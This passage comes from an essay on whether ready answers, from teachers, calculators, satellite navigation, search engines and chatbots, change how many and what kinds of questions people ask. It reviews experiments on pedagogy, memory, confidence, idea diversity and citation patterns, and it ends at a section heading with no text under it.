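Some educators have long worried that answering children's questions does harm. ASCD recounts that Rousseau thought it would make children too trusting of adults, and that the English educator Susan Isaacs told teachers at her school to help children find answers for themselves. For example, children there who asked what was inside a frog were given a dead frog and a knife.

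Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues, in *The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy*, found experimental support for part of this worry. They built a toy from coloured pipes with four hidden functions. Pulling out a tube made it squeak, a button lit up another tube, a pad played notes, and a mirror inside a third tube reversed the child's face. At a science museum, 85 preschoolers each saw the toy in one of four ways:

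- **Taught:** the experimenter said she would show how the toy worked, made it squeak twice and said, "This is how my toy works!"
- **Interrupted:** she did the same, then said she had forgotten something and had to stop.
- **Accident:** she pretended to have just found the toy and to have made it squeak by accident, then did it again.
- **No demonstration:** she just showed the child the toy.

She then left all the children to play, after inviting them to figure out how the toy worked.

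| What the child saw | Playing time (seconds) | Kinds of action tried | Share of time on the squeaker | Other functions found, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taught | 119 | 4.00 | 68% | 0.72 |
| Interrupted | 180 | 5.30 | 53% | 1.30 |
| Accident | 133 | 5.90 | 38% | 1.20 |
| No demonstration | 206 | 6.15 | not applicable | 1.15 |

The taught children tried fewer kinds of action and found fewer of the other functions. The differences were statistically significant when Bonawitz and colleagues compared the taught children with the other three groups together. The interrupted lesson is the most useful comparison because the demonstration was identical, but the children had a reason to think the adult hadn't finished. They found nearly twice as many of the other functions as the taught children did. Inviting the taught children to figure out the toy didn't remove the difference.

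Bonawitz and colleagues argue that the taught children made a reasonable inference. Suppose a child thinks there is a 50% chance that the toy also lights up. If an adult makes it squeak by accident, the child has no reason to change that estimate. But an adult who knows the toy and is trying to explain it would probably show the light if there were one, say nine times out of ten. That adult would show just the squeak every time if the toy had no light, and one time in ten if it had one. Seeing just the squeak therefore lowers the chance of a light to 0.1 / (1 + 0.1), or about 9%.

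A second experiment, with the same toy and 64 children, tested this reasoning. Children whom the experimenter taught directly found an average of 0.50 other functions, those who watched her teach another child found 0.75, and those who watched her give the same lesson to their own parent found 1.31. The children seemed to assume that a lesson for another child covered what they needed to know, while a lesson for an adult might not. They may instead have paid less attention when she taught their parent, though they learned about the squeak equally well in both cases.

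Neither experiment counted questions, so applying the result to questions assumes that people ask less for the same reason these children explored less. The experimenter also hid three of the four functions on purpose. If she had shown all four, the children would have learned more and had little left to find. Bonawitz and colleagues therefore suggest that letting learners explore first may sometimes help, especially when the teacher's own knowledge is limited, but they don't conclude that teaching is bad.

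Museum studies give mixed support for that advice. *Understanding Parents' Roles in Children's Learning and Engagement* describes a study in which children talked with more engagement when their parents asked them for explanations and with less when their parents did the explaining, though parents may also explain more to children who are already losing interest. But *He Fell in and That's How He Became a Fossil!* cites a study of a gear exhibit in which children explored more systematically if their parents talked about causes just as the children began.

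### Why some answers lead to more questions

These results are compatible. People can ask far more questions when someone is available to answer. A reply that explains something may prompt another question, while one that seems to cover everything gives people a reason to stop. "He thought it was milk" introduces a mistake, and a child can then ask why there was juice in the milk pitcher. The same explanation can have either effect. "This is how my toy works!" suggests that the toy only squeaks, but on Bonawitz and colleagues' account, "This is one of the things my toy does" should have kept the children looking.

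How much an answer discourages further search should depend on what people expect the answerer to mention. In the example above, the chance of a light fell to 9% because the child expected the adult to be thorough. If the child had expected the adult to show a light only half the time, it would have fallen only to 33%. So a source known to be thorough should discourage further search more than one known to be less thorough, even when both give the same answer.

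None of these studies compared how many questions learners asked after the same explanation, with and without a sign that it was complete. The study with the interrupted lesson comes closest.

### A patient adult and a chatbot

A chatbot shares a tutor's main advantages, since it can respond to one person at a time with no classmates listening. It is also more likely than a parent to provide an explanation. *Embedding Scientific Explanations Into Storybooks Impacts Children's Scientific Discourse and Learning* cites a study in which parents gave causal explanations only half the time when children asked about causes. In *When will it be over?*, a study of children's questions about COVID-19, parents who felt they knew enough were more likely to explain.

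But hearing a parent sometimes say "I don't know" can also be useful, because it teaches a child that the parent's answers leave things out. A chatbot that answers almost everything fluently gives fewer such clues, so people may be more inclined to assume that what it leaves out is unimportant or doesn't exist. Adults may be less likely to do this than preschoolers, because they can learn from experience that chatbots omit things.

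A parent also knows what the child already understands. If a child asks how fish breathe, a parent can bring up the fish they saw at the aquarium last week and stop when the child has heard enough. ASCD suggests that teachers find it harder to give suitable answers because they know less about each child. A chatbot may store notes about a user, but it usually has only the information people have given it.

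Adults also ask questions. The tutors in Graesser and Person's study asked about 80% of the questions in their sessions, mostly to find out what the student knew. Such questions can reveal gaps the student hadn't noticed, whereas a chatbot normally waits for the user to ask. Parents sometimes respond to a question by asking the child what the answer might be. In Kurkul and Corriveau's recordings, children offered their own explanation in 7 of the 20 cases where an adult responded this way to a how or why question, compared with 4 of the 38 where the adult gave a good explanation.

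An adult's question can also influence what a child believes. In *Children change their answers in response to neutral follow-up questions*, Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2020) found that children may change their answer just because someone who seems to know the right one asks again. An AI tutor that replies with questions could also lead learners to drop a correct answer, because they take the question as a sign that they were wrong.

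## Calculators and satellite navigation

A parent or tutor can answer almost any question and ask one back, whereas a calculator only does arithmetic and a satellite navigation system gives little besides directions. Each device spares people one kind of mental work, and both have been around long enough for researchers to see what people do with the effort they save.

### What calculators did to pupils' skills

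In 1974, a calculator that could only add, subtract, multiply and divide cost nearly $50. Within a few years the price had fallen so far that almost every American home had one, as Ellington (2000) recounts in the doctoral dissertation *Effects of Hand-Held Calculators on Precollege Students in Mathematics Classes*. Parents and teachers worried that children who used calculators would never learn arithmetic, and researchers spent much of the next 25 years testing this.

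Many of the early studies were small. Hembree (1984), in *Model for meta-analysis of research in education*, combined 79 reports of studies comparing pupils who learned with calculators and pupils who learned the same material without them. Meta-analysis puts results from different tests on one scale, usually by dividing the difference between two groups' average scores by the spread of the scores. The reports yielded 529 measures of achievement or attitude. Hembree found that using calculators alongside ordinary lessons improved the average pupil's pencil-and-paper skills in every grade except the fourth, when American pupils are nine or ten. In that grade, sustained use appeared to damage basic skills. Pupils with calculators also liked mathematics more and were more confident in their own ability. Hembree and Donald Dessart, who had supervised the dissertation, published the analysis as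 a journal article in 1986.

Ellington repeated the exercise with 53 studies from 1984 to June 2000, which yielded 307 measures, and published a version with 54 studies in 2003. Both analyses separated tests in which pupils could use a calculator from tests in which they could not. The first kind measures what a pupil can do with the machine, and the second what the pupil can still do alone. The table shows how calculator users did at computation, compared with pupils who had learned without one:

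| Pupils' ability | Studies from 1969–1982, calculator allowed in test | Studies from 1969–1982, no calculator in test | Studies from 1984–2000, calculator allowed in test | Studies from 1984–2000, no calculator in test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Better | No effect | Better | Better |
| Average | Better | Better, but worse in fourth grade | Better | Better in high school, no effect in earlier grades |
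| High | No effect | No effect | Better | No effect |

Brian Smith's smaller 1997 meta-analysis of 24 studies did not reproduce the harm Hembree found in fourth grade, and showed no significant effect on achievement in grades four to six. Hembree's result may have been chance, since testing many combinations of grade and ability is likely to produce some odd results. It may also have been real, because pupils of that age were often learning long multiplication and division, and a calculator takes away practice just when they need it.

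These studies settle the old worry about calculators fairly well, at least where pupils used them alongside ordinary lessons. But the studies measured how well pupils answered problems that someone else had set.

### Whether pupils moved on to other problems

*Using Calculators in Pre College Education* (1981), an annual review of the research, found that cutting pencil-and-paper practice did not appear to harm achievement. Reviews give less information about how classes used the time this freed. Ellington describes a review from the same period by Marilyn Suydam, of Ohio State University, in which pupils with calculators attempted hard problems more readily and used more methods to solve them, though their scores on problem-solving tests were not significantly different. In another review, by Rabe, teachers said that pupils with calculators were more likely to check whether an answer was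 reasonable before moving on. These impressions may partly reflect what the teachers hoped to see.

The Calculator-Aware Number project, which began in English and Welsh primary schools in 1986, tested the idea much more thoroughly. Children always had a calculator and decided for themselves when to use it. Teachers stopped teaching the standard written methods, such as column multiplication, and emphasised mental arithmetic and investigating how numbers work.

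The children did meet different problems. Foxman and Duffin (1997), in *Who Is Being Sensible about Calculators?*, report that many of them encountered decimals and negative numbers much earlier than usual and could use more realistic numbers. A child who types 3 − 5 into a calculator gets a negative number whether or not the class has studied negative numbers. Duffin was the project's own evaluator, but a similar Australian project, which ran from 1990 to 1994 and had comparison groups without calculators, produced very similar results.

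*Towards a calculator-aware number curriculum* (Ruthven, 2009) describes a pupil who divided 1 by 4, saw 0.25 and guessed that a quarter must be 0.25, then tested the guess by adding 0.25 four times and by multiplying it by 4. The ready answer gave the child something new to check, as Kelly's side would expect. Another child wanted to know what to subtract from 67 to get 18, tried 40, got 27 and raised the guess. Trial and error works well when each trial takes four or five key presses, but it is a poor method when each one means a written sum.

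Bierhoff objected in 1996 that pupils who use a calculator to continue the pattern 91, 81, 71 contribute hardly more than if the teacher had dictated the numbers. Ruthven replied that pupils have to tell the calculator to keep subtracting 10 before it will produce the pattern. A child who continues the pattern on paper can just copy how the numbers look.

Ruthven and two colleagues later followed children who started at the project schools after the project's extra support had ended, and compared them with pupils at matched schools. At age seven, after allowing for general attainment, pupils in the former project schools were more likely to have high marks in mathematics and also more likely to have low ones. Teachers' comments suggested this was because open-ended investigation stretched successful pupils but gave struggling ones less systematic help. By age 11 there was no substantial difference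 in marks.

Among older pupils, 38% of a sample of 29 from the former project schools solved every problem in a set in their heads, compared with 19% of 27 from the other schools. When the researchers asked for the price of five 19p stamps, 55% of the project-school pupils used an efficient mental method, such as subtracting 5p from five times 20p, compared with 22% of the others. The samples are small, but they show no sign that early access to calculators made children dependent on them. On the stamp problem, 7 of the 29 used a calculator, compared with 9 of the 27.

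Most schools changed much less. Foxman and Duffin cite a study of 19 countries at the start of the 1980s, which found that calculators had a negligible influence on mathematics teaching. Ellington reports that fewer than one in five American elementary teachers allowed them in lessons in 1982. *Educators Adding Up Benefits of Calculators* (Los Angeles Times, 1987) reported that 20% to 50% of elementary classes were using them to some extent. In 1992 a British writer, Costello, called calculators "A Failed Revolution", meaning that the revolution had never taken place. A few years later Foxman and Duffin still saw little effect on the curriculum, even in secondary schools where calculators were easy to get. Surveys found that many teachers were reluctant to use them, and that a significant number of teachers and pupils considered them cheating.

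Graphing calculators, which draw the curve of an equation on a small screen, had more effect. Ellington notes that textbooks began in the later 1990s to include examples and problem sets that pupils could not do without one.

### Tools that reorganise a task

The psychologist Roy Pea had already offered a way to describe the gap between the project schools and the rest. In *Beyond Amplification* (1985), Pea argues that people usually treat computers as amplifiers, which let them do the same mental work faster or do more of it, but he prefers to see them as reorganisers, which change what the work consists of. A shopping list, for example, replaces the task of remembering with the tasks of writing things down, bringing the list and reading it, without strengthening anyone's memory. In *Cognitive Technologies for Mathematics Education*, Pea starts by assuming that intelligence depends on the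 relation between the mind and the tools a culture provides, with written language as an early case.

The two views lead to different predictions about calculators in schools. If a calculator is only an amplifier, pupils should do the same exercises faster and get more of them right. If it reorganises the task, a different part of the task should become the difficult one.

In one of Ruthven's problems, pupils had to work out how many coaches would carry 313 people at 42 to a coach, and how many places would be left. Long division gives 7 remainder 19, and a pupil who thinks about the remainder can see that 19 people still need a seat. A calculator gives 7.452380952. About 60% of the pupils used a calculator at some point, and few of them had trouble with the keys, but some struggled to interpret the result. Karen assumed that she had made a mistake, typed the same division again, got the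 same number, and then tried dividing 42 by 313. Damon took the ".4" to mean four spare places. Others worked out that seven coaches hold 294 people, which is 19 short of 313, and answered seven coaches with 19 places to spare.

Joanne got the right answer in a different way. She tried 12 coaches, then 10, then 8, and found that eight coaches hold 336 people, which leaves 23 places. Because the calculator did all the multiplying, she could focus on what each result meant.

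This fits Pea's view, since the division became trivial and the hard parts were choosing what to calculate and interpreting the result. Ruthven adds that these pupils had received little teaching in how to use a calculator, because by then national tests often required written working or banned calculators. So the example shows what pupils do when a task changes and the teaching doesn't. Pupils who had practised interpreting decimals might have done better.

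For whole curricula, the evidence supports a weaker claim than Pea's. Calculators made it possible to give children different problems, but the problems hardly changed except where teachers or publishers rewrote them. *How does the use of calculators in primary schools affect mathematics teaching?* (Cambridge Mathematics, 2017) similarly recommends treating calculators as a reason to redesign the curriculum rather than as an addition to the old one. In *EEF publishes new review of evidence on Maths teaching*, the Education Endowment Foundation, a British charity, advises teachers to show pupils how to use calculators, for example by estimating an answer before calculating it.

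Saving people effort with ready answers doesn't by itself lead them to ask better questions. A pupil who uses a calculator to finish an exercise in ten seconds still has to do the next one. Kelly could fairly reply that this example applies to people who cannot choose their questions, and that adults at home can.

### What walkers learn from a route

With satellite navigation, travellers no longer have to work out which way to go at each junction. In 2008, Toru Ishikawa and co-authors compared people who walked routes using a GPS device, using a paper map, or after being shown the way. The GPS users walked farther and stopped more often than the other two groups. They also drew less accurate sketch maps than the people who had been shown the way.

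A British Psychological Society digest of the study gives three possible explanations from the researchers. The participants may not have been familiar with the technology, the small screen could not always show both their position and the destination, and a constantly updating display encourages people to look down instead of around. The first two matter less now that most people carry a phone with a large screen and often use its map, but the third applies just as much.

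Ishikawa and Takahashi (2013), in *Relationships between Methods for Presenting Information on Navigation Tools*, came closer to isolating the effect of being shown the route. They compared a tool that displayed the route to a goal with a paper map that did not. People shown the route followed it and were later worse at recognising scenes they had passed. The map users had to plan their own route, which gave them a reason to look at the streets. Ishikawa and Takahashi cite several earlier studies in which users of navigation tools learned the layout of an area less accurately than people with maps or direct experience of the route. *Online mobile map* (2022) cites others in which reliance on such tools impaired spatial learning.

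This matters for questions because people rarely wonder about things they haven't noticed, such as a bend in the road or a chapel with bricked-up windows. But the experiments tested walkers' memory and did not record what they wondered about, and a person can recognise a street without being curious about it.

The experiments were also short. Louisa Dahmani and Véronique Bohbot (2020) looked for slower effects by testing 50 regular drivers on navigation tasks in a virtual environment. Those who had used GPS more over their lives had worse spatial memory when they had to find the way without it. That could mean that GPS weakens spatial memory, or that people with poor spatial memory use GPS more. Dahmani and Bohbot tested some of the drivers again three years later, and spatial memory had declined more steeply in those who had used GPS more in the meantime. The researchers also found that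 the heavier users had not started using GPS because they thought their sense of direction was poor, which makes the second explanation less likely.

However, only 13 drivers took part in the follow-up, few enough that two or three unusual people could produce a trend or hide one. The design is still a good model for studying questions, since Monosov's worry about ready answers also concerns a change that builds up over years. Researchers would need to record what people ask without a chatbot, wait, and then record it again, with many more than 13 people.

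### Whether people go to different places

In navigation, choosing where to go is the closest equivalent to choosing which questions to ask. The walking experiments cannot show whether satellite navigation changes where people go, because the researchers chose the destinations. Someone using it could remember less of every journey and still see far more of a city.

Satellite navigation could widen or narrow the range of places people visit. It makes an unfamiliar address nearly as easy to reach as a familiar one, so people should choose to visit a wider range of places, such as a restaurant across town. But they should also come across fewer places by accident, because the device keeps them on an efficient route and they seldom get lost. Some designers of tourist guides have tried hiding the map during the visit so that people stray from the direct route.

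As with the neighbours and their questions, each person might visit more places while the city's residents as a group visit fewer, for instance if an app recommends the same three cafés to everyone. To measure both, a researcher could randomly assign people to use navigation or a plain map for several months, then count the different places each person visited and measure how much their lists overlapped. The researcher would need to record accidental stops separately, because a rise in planned visits could otherwise hide a loss of unplanned ones.

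Navigation research so far suggests that the form of an answer matters. A map and a set of directions can both get a walker to the station, but the map leaves the walker to choose the way, and people who make those choices seem to notice more of their surroundings. A list of search results is somewhat like a map, while a chatbot's single written answer is more like a set of directions. The analogy is limited, because missing a dissenting source is different from missing a chapel on a walk, and the walking studies can't show how much it matters.

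### Where the comparison with chatbots breaks down

Calculators and satellite navigation each answer one narrow type of question, and the user usually hasn't chosen the problem. A teacher sets the exercise, and an appointment or an experimenter determines the destination. A person using a chatbot at home chooses the subject, so an increase or decrease in curiosity is more likely to show.

A chatbot also takes over more of the task. Ruthven's pupils had to decide which numbers to divide and how to interpret 7.45 coaches, and nearly all of their thinking and mistakes came in those two steps. Someone can paste the whole coach problem into a chatbot and read that the trip needs eight coaches, with 23 places to spare, without having formed a question. But the same person can then ask whether seven coaches and a minibus would be cheaper, which a calculator can't help with until somebody has found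 the prices.

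## Search engines

A search engine can find those prices and most other facts on the web. Google started in 1998, so researchers have had more than two decades to study people who can look up almost anything. Most of the studies measure people's memory, their confidence or the ideas they come up with, and few directly examine the questions people ask. Memory, confidence and ideas could all affect those questions, but researchers have usually assumed this link without testing it.

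### What people remember

The term "Google effect" comes from *Google Effects on Memory*, by Sparrow, Liu and Wegner (2011), a set of four experiments published in *Science*. In some of them, participants typed trivia statements into a computer. Those who believed the computer would save the statements later recalled fewer of them than those who believed it would erase them. People were also better at remembering which folder held a statement than at remembering the statement itself.

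The other experiment tested whether people think of the internet as soon as they don't know something. Participants answered a block of easy or hard trivia questions, such as "Did Benjamin Franklin give piano lessons?" Then, while holding a six-digit number in memory, they saw words in red or blue and pressed a key to show each word's colour. People are usually slower to name the colour of a word that is already on their mind. After hard questions, participants were especially slow on "Google" and "Yahoo" compared with "Target" and "Nike". Sparrow and colleagues concluded that not knowing an answer makes people think of searching.

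The colour-naming experiment failed to replicate when Colin Camerer and colleagues repeated it in 2018, even though they used 234 participants. The original paper gives its sample size as 46 in one place and 69 in another. The experiment was one of 21 that they repeated from social science papers in *Nature* and *Science*, which did not include the experiments on saved statements. According to the Center for Open Science's *Do social science research findings published in Nature and Science replicate?* (2018), eight of the 21 showed no significant effect when repeated, and the effects overall were about half as large as in the originals.

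Betsy Sparrow objected that the replication showed participants the same words several times, gave them one number to remember per block instead of one per word, and used dated computer terms. In *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a "Google Stroop effect"*, Hesselmann (2020) fixed all three problems and still found no effect. After hard questions, participants responded to internet words in 821 milliseconds on average and to other words in 825. The data were about five times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one. Hesselmann also points out that the original paper's main result is based on four words, each of which a participant apparently saw only once per block.

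But 57 of the 78 people who answered a question at the end of Hesselmann's study said they would normally look up a hard question online. People can be in the habit of searching even if the word "Google" doesn't slow them down by a few milliseconds.

Gong and Yang (2024), in *Google effects on memory*, combined 35 comparisons from 22 articles, with 30,889 participants, and found a moderate overall effect. This doesn't settle whether people remember less when they can search. The comparisons cover several outcomes, including mental load, confidence in one's own mind and brain activity, and the articles include Sparrow's experiments as well as studies of smartphones and of problem internet use among teenagers. Individual effects range from −0.85 to 4.38 standard deviations. The largest would put the average person in one group beyond practically everyone in the other, which is hard to believe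 of any change in memory. Gong and Yang also left out unpublished studies, which are more likely to have found no effect.

The results on saved statements are more relevant to which questions people ask than those on colours. Someone who remembers which website has a fact, but not the fact itself, is less likely to notice that it conflicts with something they read today. If people remember less, they might therefore ask fewer questions that combine subjects. This is plausible, but these experiments tested only memory.

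### What people think they know

In 2015, Matthew Fisher, Mariel Goddu and Frank Keil reported nine experiments on whether searching changes how much people think they know. In the basic design, as Fisher describes it in a short article, participants considered questions such as how a zipper works. Half looked up the answers online, and the researchers gave the other half the answers they would have found. Both groups then rated how well they could explain unrelated topics without outside help. The people who had searched gave themselves higher ratings.

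Both groups read the same information, so the searchers hadn't simply learned more. Both also rated themselves on topics the searches hadn't covered. The two groups should have known about the same amount about those topics, so the searchers were probably overrating themselves. In follow-up experiments, people gave themselves higher ratings even when their searches had turned up nothing useful. Fisher concludes that people mistake access to information for their own knowledge.

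The finding has held up better than the colour-naming result. Eliseev and Marsh (2023) replicated it across four experiments in *Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability*, again comparing people who searched for explanations with people who only read them.

Inflated confidence could reduce the number of questions people ask. According to information gap theory, people become curious when they notice that they are missing information, and a person who feels able to explain the phases of the moon notices no gap. But confident people might ask more if they are less embarrassed to do so. Researchers could test this by adding a step to Fisher's experiment in which participants write down anything they would still like to know about the new topics. If searchers wrote less, that would show that searching reduces question-asking as well as self-knowledge.

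### How quickly people reach for a search engine

Benjamin Storm, Sean Stone and Aaron Benjamin studied whether one search makes the next more likely. According to UC Santa Cruz's *Study finds that the more you Google…* (2016), participants first answered hard trivia questions, one group from memory and the other with the internet. Everyone then answered easier questions, such as what a baby goat is called, and could choose whether to use Google.

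People who had searched for answers to hard questions were more likely to search for answers to easy ones, even when that meant getting up from a sofa to use an old, slow iPod touch. They also spent less time trying to remember before they searched, and 30% of them didn't try to answer even one easy question from memory, according to the publisher's press release, *How the Internet is increasingly taking over human memory* (Cision).

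Searching was sensible in one respect, since participants were more accurate when they searched. The experiment does not show whether the habit lasts beyond the session, but it does show how a search log can mislead. Suppose someone comes across five hard questions and five easy ones every day, and at first searches only for the hard ones. Once searching becomes a habit, they search for all ten. The log now shows twice as many questions, and the share of hard ones has fallen from 100% to 50%, although the person is wondering about the same things as before.

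People who look up a fact may still miss questions that would have occurred to them while trying to remember it. Someone trying to remember who was king of England during the American Revolution might hesitate between George II and George III, and wonder when one succeeded the other. Someone who reads the name on a screen has less reason to wonder about that.

### Ideas from one person and from a group

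A few experiments have looked at what ideas people come up with when they can search. Coming up with ideas is closer to asking questions than remembering trivia is. The standard task is to list unusual uses for an ordinary object. In *Thinking outside the box means thinking outside the search engine*, Oppenheimer and Patterson (2025) gave students three minutes to list uses for either an umbrella or a shield, and randomly assigned them to work with or without Google. The analysis covered 244 students.

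Oppenheimer and Patterson chose an umbrella and a shield because Google was helpful for finding uses of the first but not the second. A search for uses of an umbrella led straight to a page with ten suggestions, while a search for uses of a shield gave two, blocking attacks and hitting people. Students with Google listed an average of 9.72 uses for the umbrella, compared with 7.76 for those without it. For the shield, the averages were 5.88 and 6.46, and the difference was not statistically significant.

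They then pooled the answers of randomly chosen students who had worked alone and counted the different uses in each pool. For the umbrella, pools of up to eight Google users contained more different uses than pools of the same size without Google, but pools of nine or more Google users contained fewer. For the shield, the Google users' pools contained fewer at every size.

A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose each Google user lists eight uses from the same web page and adds two of their own, while each person without Google lists three uses that everybody thinks of and five of their own. If nobody's own ideas overlap, one Google user has 10 uses and one person without Google has 8. Two Google users have 12 different uses between them, and two people without Google have 13. With five people in each group, the totals are 18 and 28. Each person lists more ideas with Google,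 but the group ends up with fewer different ones.

The real answers for the umbrella fit this explanation. Thirteen of the 68 students with Google gave the same first three uses in the same order. Thirty-one umbrella uses came from only one student each, and 20 of those came from the group without Google. That group would have produced about 14 if the two groups had been equally likely to think of them. The answers for the shield don't fit so well, because students with Google tended to give less common uses than the others did. Oppenheimer and Patterson can't explain this, though they suggest that people who expect help and don't get it may try harder.

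In an experiment by Oliva and Storm, 297 people, some with Google and some without, listed up to five uses for a brick, a nail, a paper clip and a safety pin. Individuals in the two groups produced about the same number of uses, possibly because about 80% of them reached the limit of five. In a later reanalysis, five people independently sorted the answers into distinct uses. When the answers of many people were pooled, the pools without Google had more distinct uses than those with Google, for every object and every sorter.

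Whether the ideas were better is less certain. Two judges rated the umbrella and shield ideas, and they disagreed so much that Oppenheimer and Patterson analysed each judge's ratings separately. That gave eight comparisons for each quality. On creativity, the pools without Google did better in six, worse in one and tied in one. On novelty, they did better in two, worse in one and tied in five. The evidence is weakest on novelty, the quality that matters most for questions.

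Group members never met in these experiments. People working together might notice that they had all found the same web page and look elsewhere, or they might copy one another and converge even more. Earlier research on brainstorming suggests they would converge more, since people who hear others' ideas tend to produce a narrower range of ideas. In past experiments, telling people not to copy the examples they had seen didn't help.

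The task also starts with a question that somebody else has set. Applying the result to questions assumes that people searching for a topic to investigate will converge in the same way as people searching for uses of an umbrella. That seems likely for students who type "good dissertation topics in history", and less likely for a historian who already has an archive in mind. The students in the study also took part before Google began putting AI-written summaries in its results, and researchers have only recently started to compare chatbots with web search in the same way.

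### What scholars cite

The best-known dispute outside the laboratory over whether search narrows people's interests is about scholars. In *Electronic Publication and the Narrowing of Science and Scholarship* (2008), the sociologist James Evans found that as more journal issues went online, scholars cited newer articles and concentrated their citations on fewer articles and journals. Evans suggested that browsing printed journals makes scholars come across work they weren't looking for, while searching online takes them quickly to what other scholars are reading.

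Larivière, Gingras and Archambault (2008), in *The decline in the concentration of citations, 1900–2007*, found the opposite trend. They counted the citations that more than 27 million papers received in the first two and five years after publication. At the start of the twentieth century, other papers cited only 10% to 20% of papers within two years. For papers published in 2005, the figure was 80% in medicine, 60% in natural sciences and engineering and 55% in the social sciences. The share of papers that accounted for 80% of all citations also rose:

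| Field | 1990 | 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 24% | 33% |
| Natural sciences and engineering | 23% | 28% |
| Social sciences | 19% | 28% |

Only the humanities showed no trend, perhaps because scholars there mostly cite books, which the data don't cover.

One possible reason for the disagreement is the measure of concentration. Evans used the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which economists use to judge whether a few firms dominate a market. For citations, it is the sum of each paper's squared share of the total:

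index = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The index falls when more papers share the citations, and uncited papers don't affect it. Suppose a field publishes 10 papers, and each gets a tenth of the citations. The index is 10 × (1/10)² = 0.1, and 80% of the papers account for 80% of the citations. Later the field publishes 100 papers, and 40 of them share all the citations equally. The index falls to 40 × (1/40)² = 0.025, so citations seem to have spread out a great deal. But only 32% of the papers now account for 80% of the citations, so by that measure citations have become more concentrated.

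In this case the choice of measure can't be the whole explanation, since Larivière and colleagues calculated the index too and it also fell. A better explanation is that Evans estimated how citations change when more of a journal's issues become available online, while Larivière and colleagues measured how citations changed overall, whatever the cause. Suppose that without online journals, growth in research would have raised the number of different papers a field cites from 1,000 to 1,500, and that with them the number rose only to 1,300. Evans would correctly report narrowing, because online access reduced the number by 200, and Larivière and colleagues would correctly report spreading, because the field cites 300 more papers than it used to.

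The dates support this reading. In medicine and the natural sciences, citations became more concentrated from the 1960s until about 1990, then started to spread out. Few journals were online in 1990, so something else must have started the change. Larivière and colleagues think growth in the number of papers may affect concentration after a lag of about 15 years. Whatever the cause, it could have hidden a smaller effect of online access. They admit that their data don't include online availability, but conclude that Evans's effect is marginal or an artefact. The effect may be marginal, but data on the overall trend can't show that it is an artefact.

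Their objection to Evans's finding about newer articles is stronger. A paper published in 2005 may cite what its authors read in 2002, so matching its references to what was online in 2005 can give the wrong answer. Larivière and colleagues say that Evans didn't use any fixed interval to allow for this delay, and their own earlier study found that scholars were citing increasingly older work. According to *Uncited articles and their effect on the concentration of citations* (2023), later studies also found that researchers increasingly cite older work and a wider range of journals, which suggests that search helps them find such work. But the same paper describes the debate over concentration as still open.

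Neither side measured which questions scholars asked. Citations are an imperfect measure of this, because two chemists working on very different problems may cite the same famous methods paper, and two others working on the same question may cite completely different papers. Studies of what scientists have worked on since AI tools arrived come closer, because they measure the topics of the papers themselves.

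### Which pages searchers reach

Search engines rank pages partly by how many other pages link to them. In the mid-2000s, critics feared a vicious circle in which people find popular pages first, link to them, and make them more popular still. Santo Fortunato and co-authors tested this in *Topical interests and the mitigation of search engine bias* (2006) by comparing how many links websites had with how many visits they got.

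Fortunato and co-authors found that a site with ten times as many links got only about six times as many visits. It would get about ten times as many if people followed links at random, and far more if the critics were right. Search therefore seemed to spread visits more evenly than random browsing would.

They explain this by the variety of what people search for. Everyone who searches for "football" gets the same few famous sites, but a search for "Hungarian football boots 1954" returns a short list that may not include any famous site, so an obscure page can come first. A ranking that favours popular pages concentrates traffic much less when the list is short.

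Fortunato and co-authors' finding bears more directly on questions than most research on search, because their explanation depends on people asking specific ones. But they had no record of what the same people wanted to know before search engines. People may have become more specific because specific queries get better results, or they may always have had such questions and nowhere to take them. The finding also depends on people continuing to be specific. Oppenheimer and Patterson found that students who search for "uses of an umbrella" all reach the same page.

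### What people still ask librarians

Before search engines, many people took factual questions to library reference desks, which often counted them. Among members of the Association of Research Libraries, which represents large research libraries in the United States and Canada, the number of reference questions began to fall in the late 1990s and had dropped by more than half by the early 2010s. This is a very clear case of displacement rather than a loss of curiosity, because students and scholars could now find a date or an address themselves.

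Susan Ryan (2008) sorted 6,959 questions from the reference desk at Stetson University in Florida and found that someone without a librarian's training could probably have answered 89% of them. Librarians often say instead that the questions left at the desk became harder on average, as they did on the gardeners' forum, because the easy ones moved to search engines. Search engines did take over many easy questions about the world, but people at a library also need to know where a book is or how to print something, and Google was little help with a library's printers in 2008.

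So the questions people still bring to a library's reference desk depend on what search engines can't do, which includes easy things as well as hard ones. One count at one library can't show whether the mix of easy and hard questions changed. Measuring that would take records sorted by difficulty on the same scale since the early 1990s, and most libraries recorded only how many questions they got. Even good records would leave out the people who stopped coming to the desk and the questions they asked a search engine instead.

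## Experiments comparing chatbots with web search

Experiments can fill some of the gaps in records like a library's, and several teams have run them with chatbots and search engines. Most teams were studying how much people learn, and only some recorded what people asked.

### Eight days of learning about nutrition

Mittal, Blodgett and Liao (2026) provide the most detailed record of people's questions in *Learning by Chatting?* They recruited 80 people through the paid research site Prolific and randomly assigned 40 to ChatGPT and 40 to Google. The Google group added "-ai" to every search to remove Google's AI-written summary. Each morning for eight days, participants received a short prompt about nutrition and meal planning, such as how to read a food label or how to eat well while travelling. They spent at least ten minutes learning about the topic with their tool, then wrote a diary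 entry about how they had searched, what they had learned and what had annoyed them. At the end of the study, they took a test.

The researchers classified the diary entries from days two to eight using a model that divides information seeking into behaviours such as starting, browsing and verifying. One entry could show several behaviours.

| What the diary entry described | ChatGPT (98 entries) | Google (140 entries) |
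|---|---|---|
| Opening with a narrow question | 32.7% | 3.6% |
| Following up with a question or link of the person's own choosing | 36.7% | 27.9% |
| Following up on something the tool suggested | 4.1% | 5.0% |
| Browsing with no particular question in mind | 9.2% | 44.3% |
| Choosing information by how credible the source was | 0% | 30.7% |
| Checking another source | 3.1% | 19.3% |
| Taking away facts or principles | 66.3% | 97.1% |
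| Taking away a finished product, such as a meal plan | 46.9% | 6.4% |

One Google user searched for how much protein, fat and carbohydrate a balanced meal should contain. One ChatGPT user asked how much a person should eat per day, giving a rough height, weight and activity level. The ChatGPT user's question is narrower but not obviously worse. People have always wanted to ask questions like this, and search engines handle them badly.

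The rows on browsing and credibility partly reflect differences between the tools, because ChatGPT's single answer gives people much less to browse than a list of links does.

ChatGPT users followed up on their own initiative somewhat more often than Google users. This is the diaries' closest measure of depth, and it weakly supports Kelly's expectation that answers lead to more questions. But the gap is small, and the category also includes clicking on links. Few people in either group followed the tool's suggestions, so there is little sign that ChatGPT users relied on it to suggest their questions.

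### Why people may have asked narrower questions

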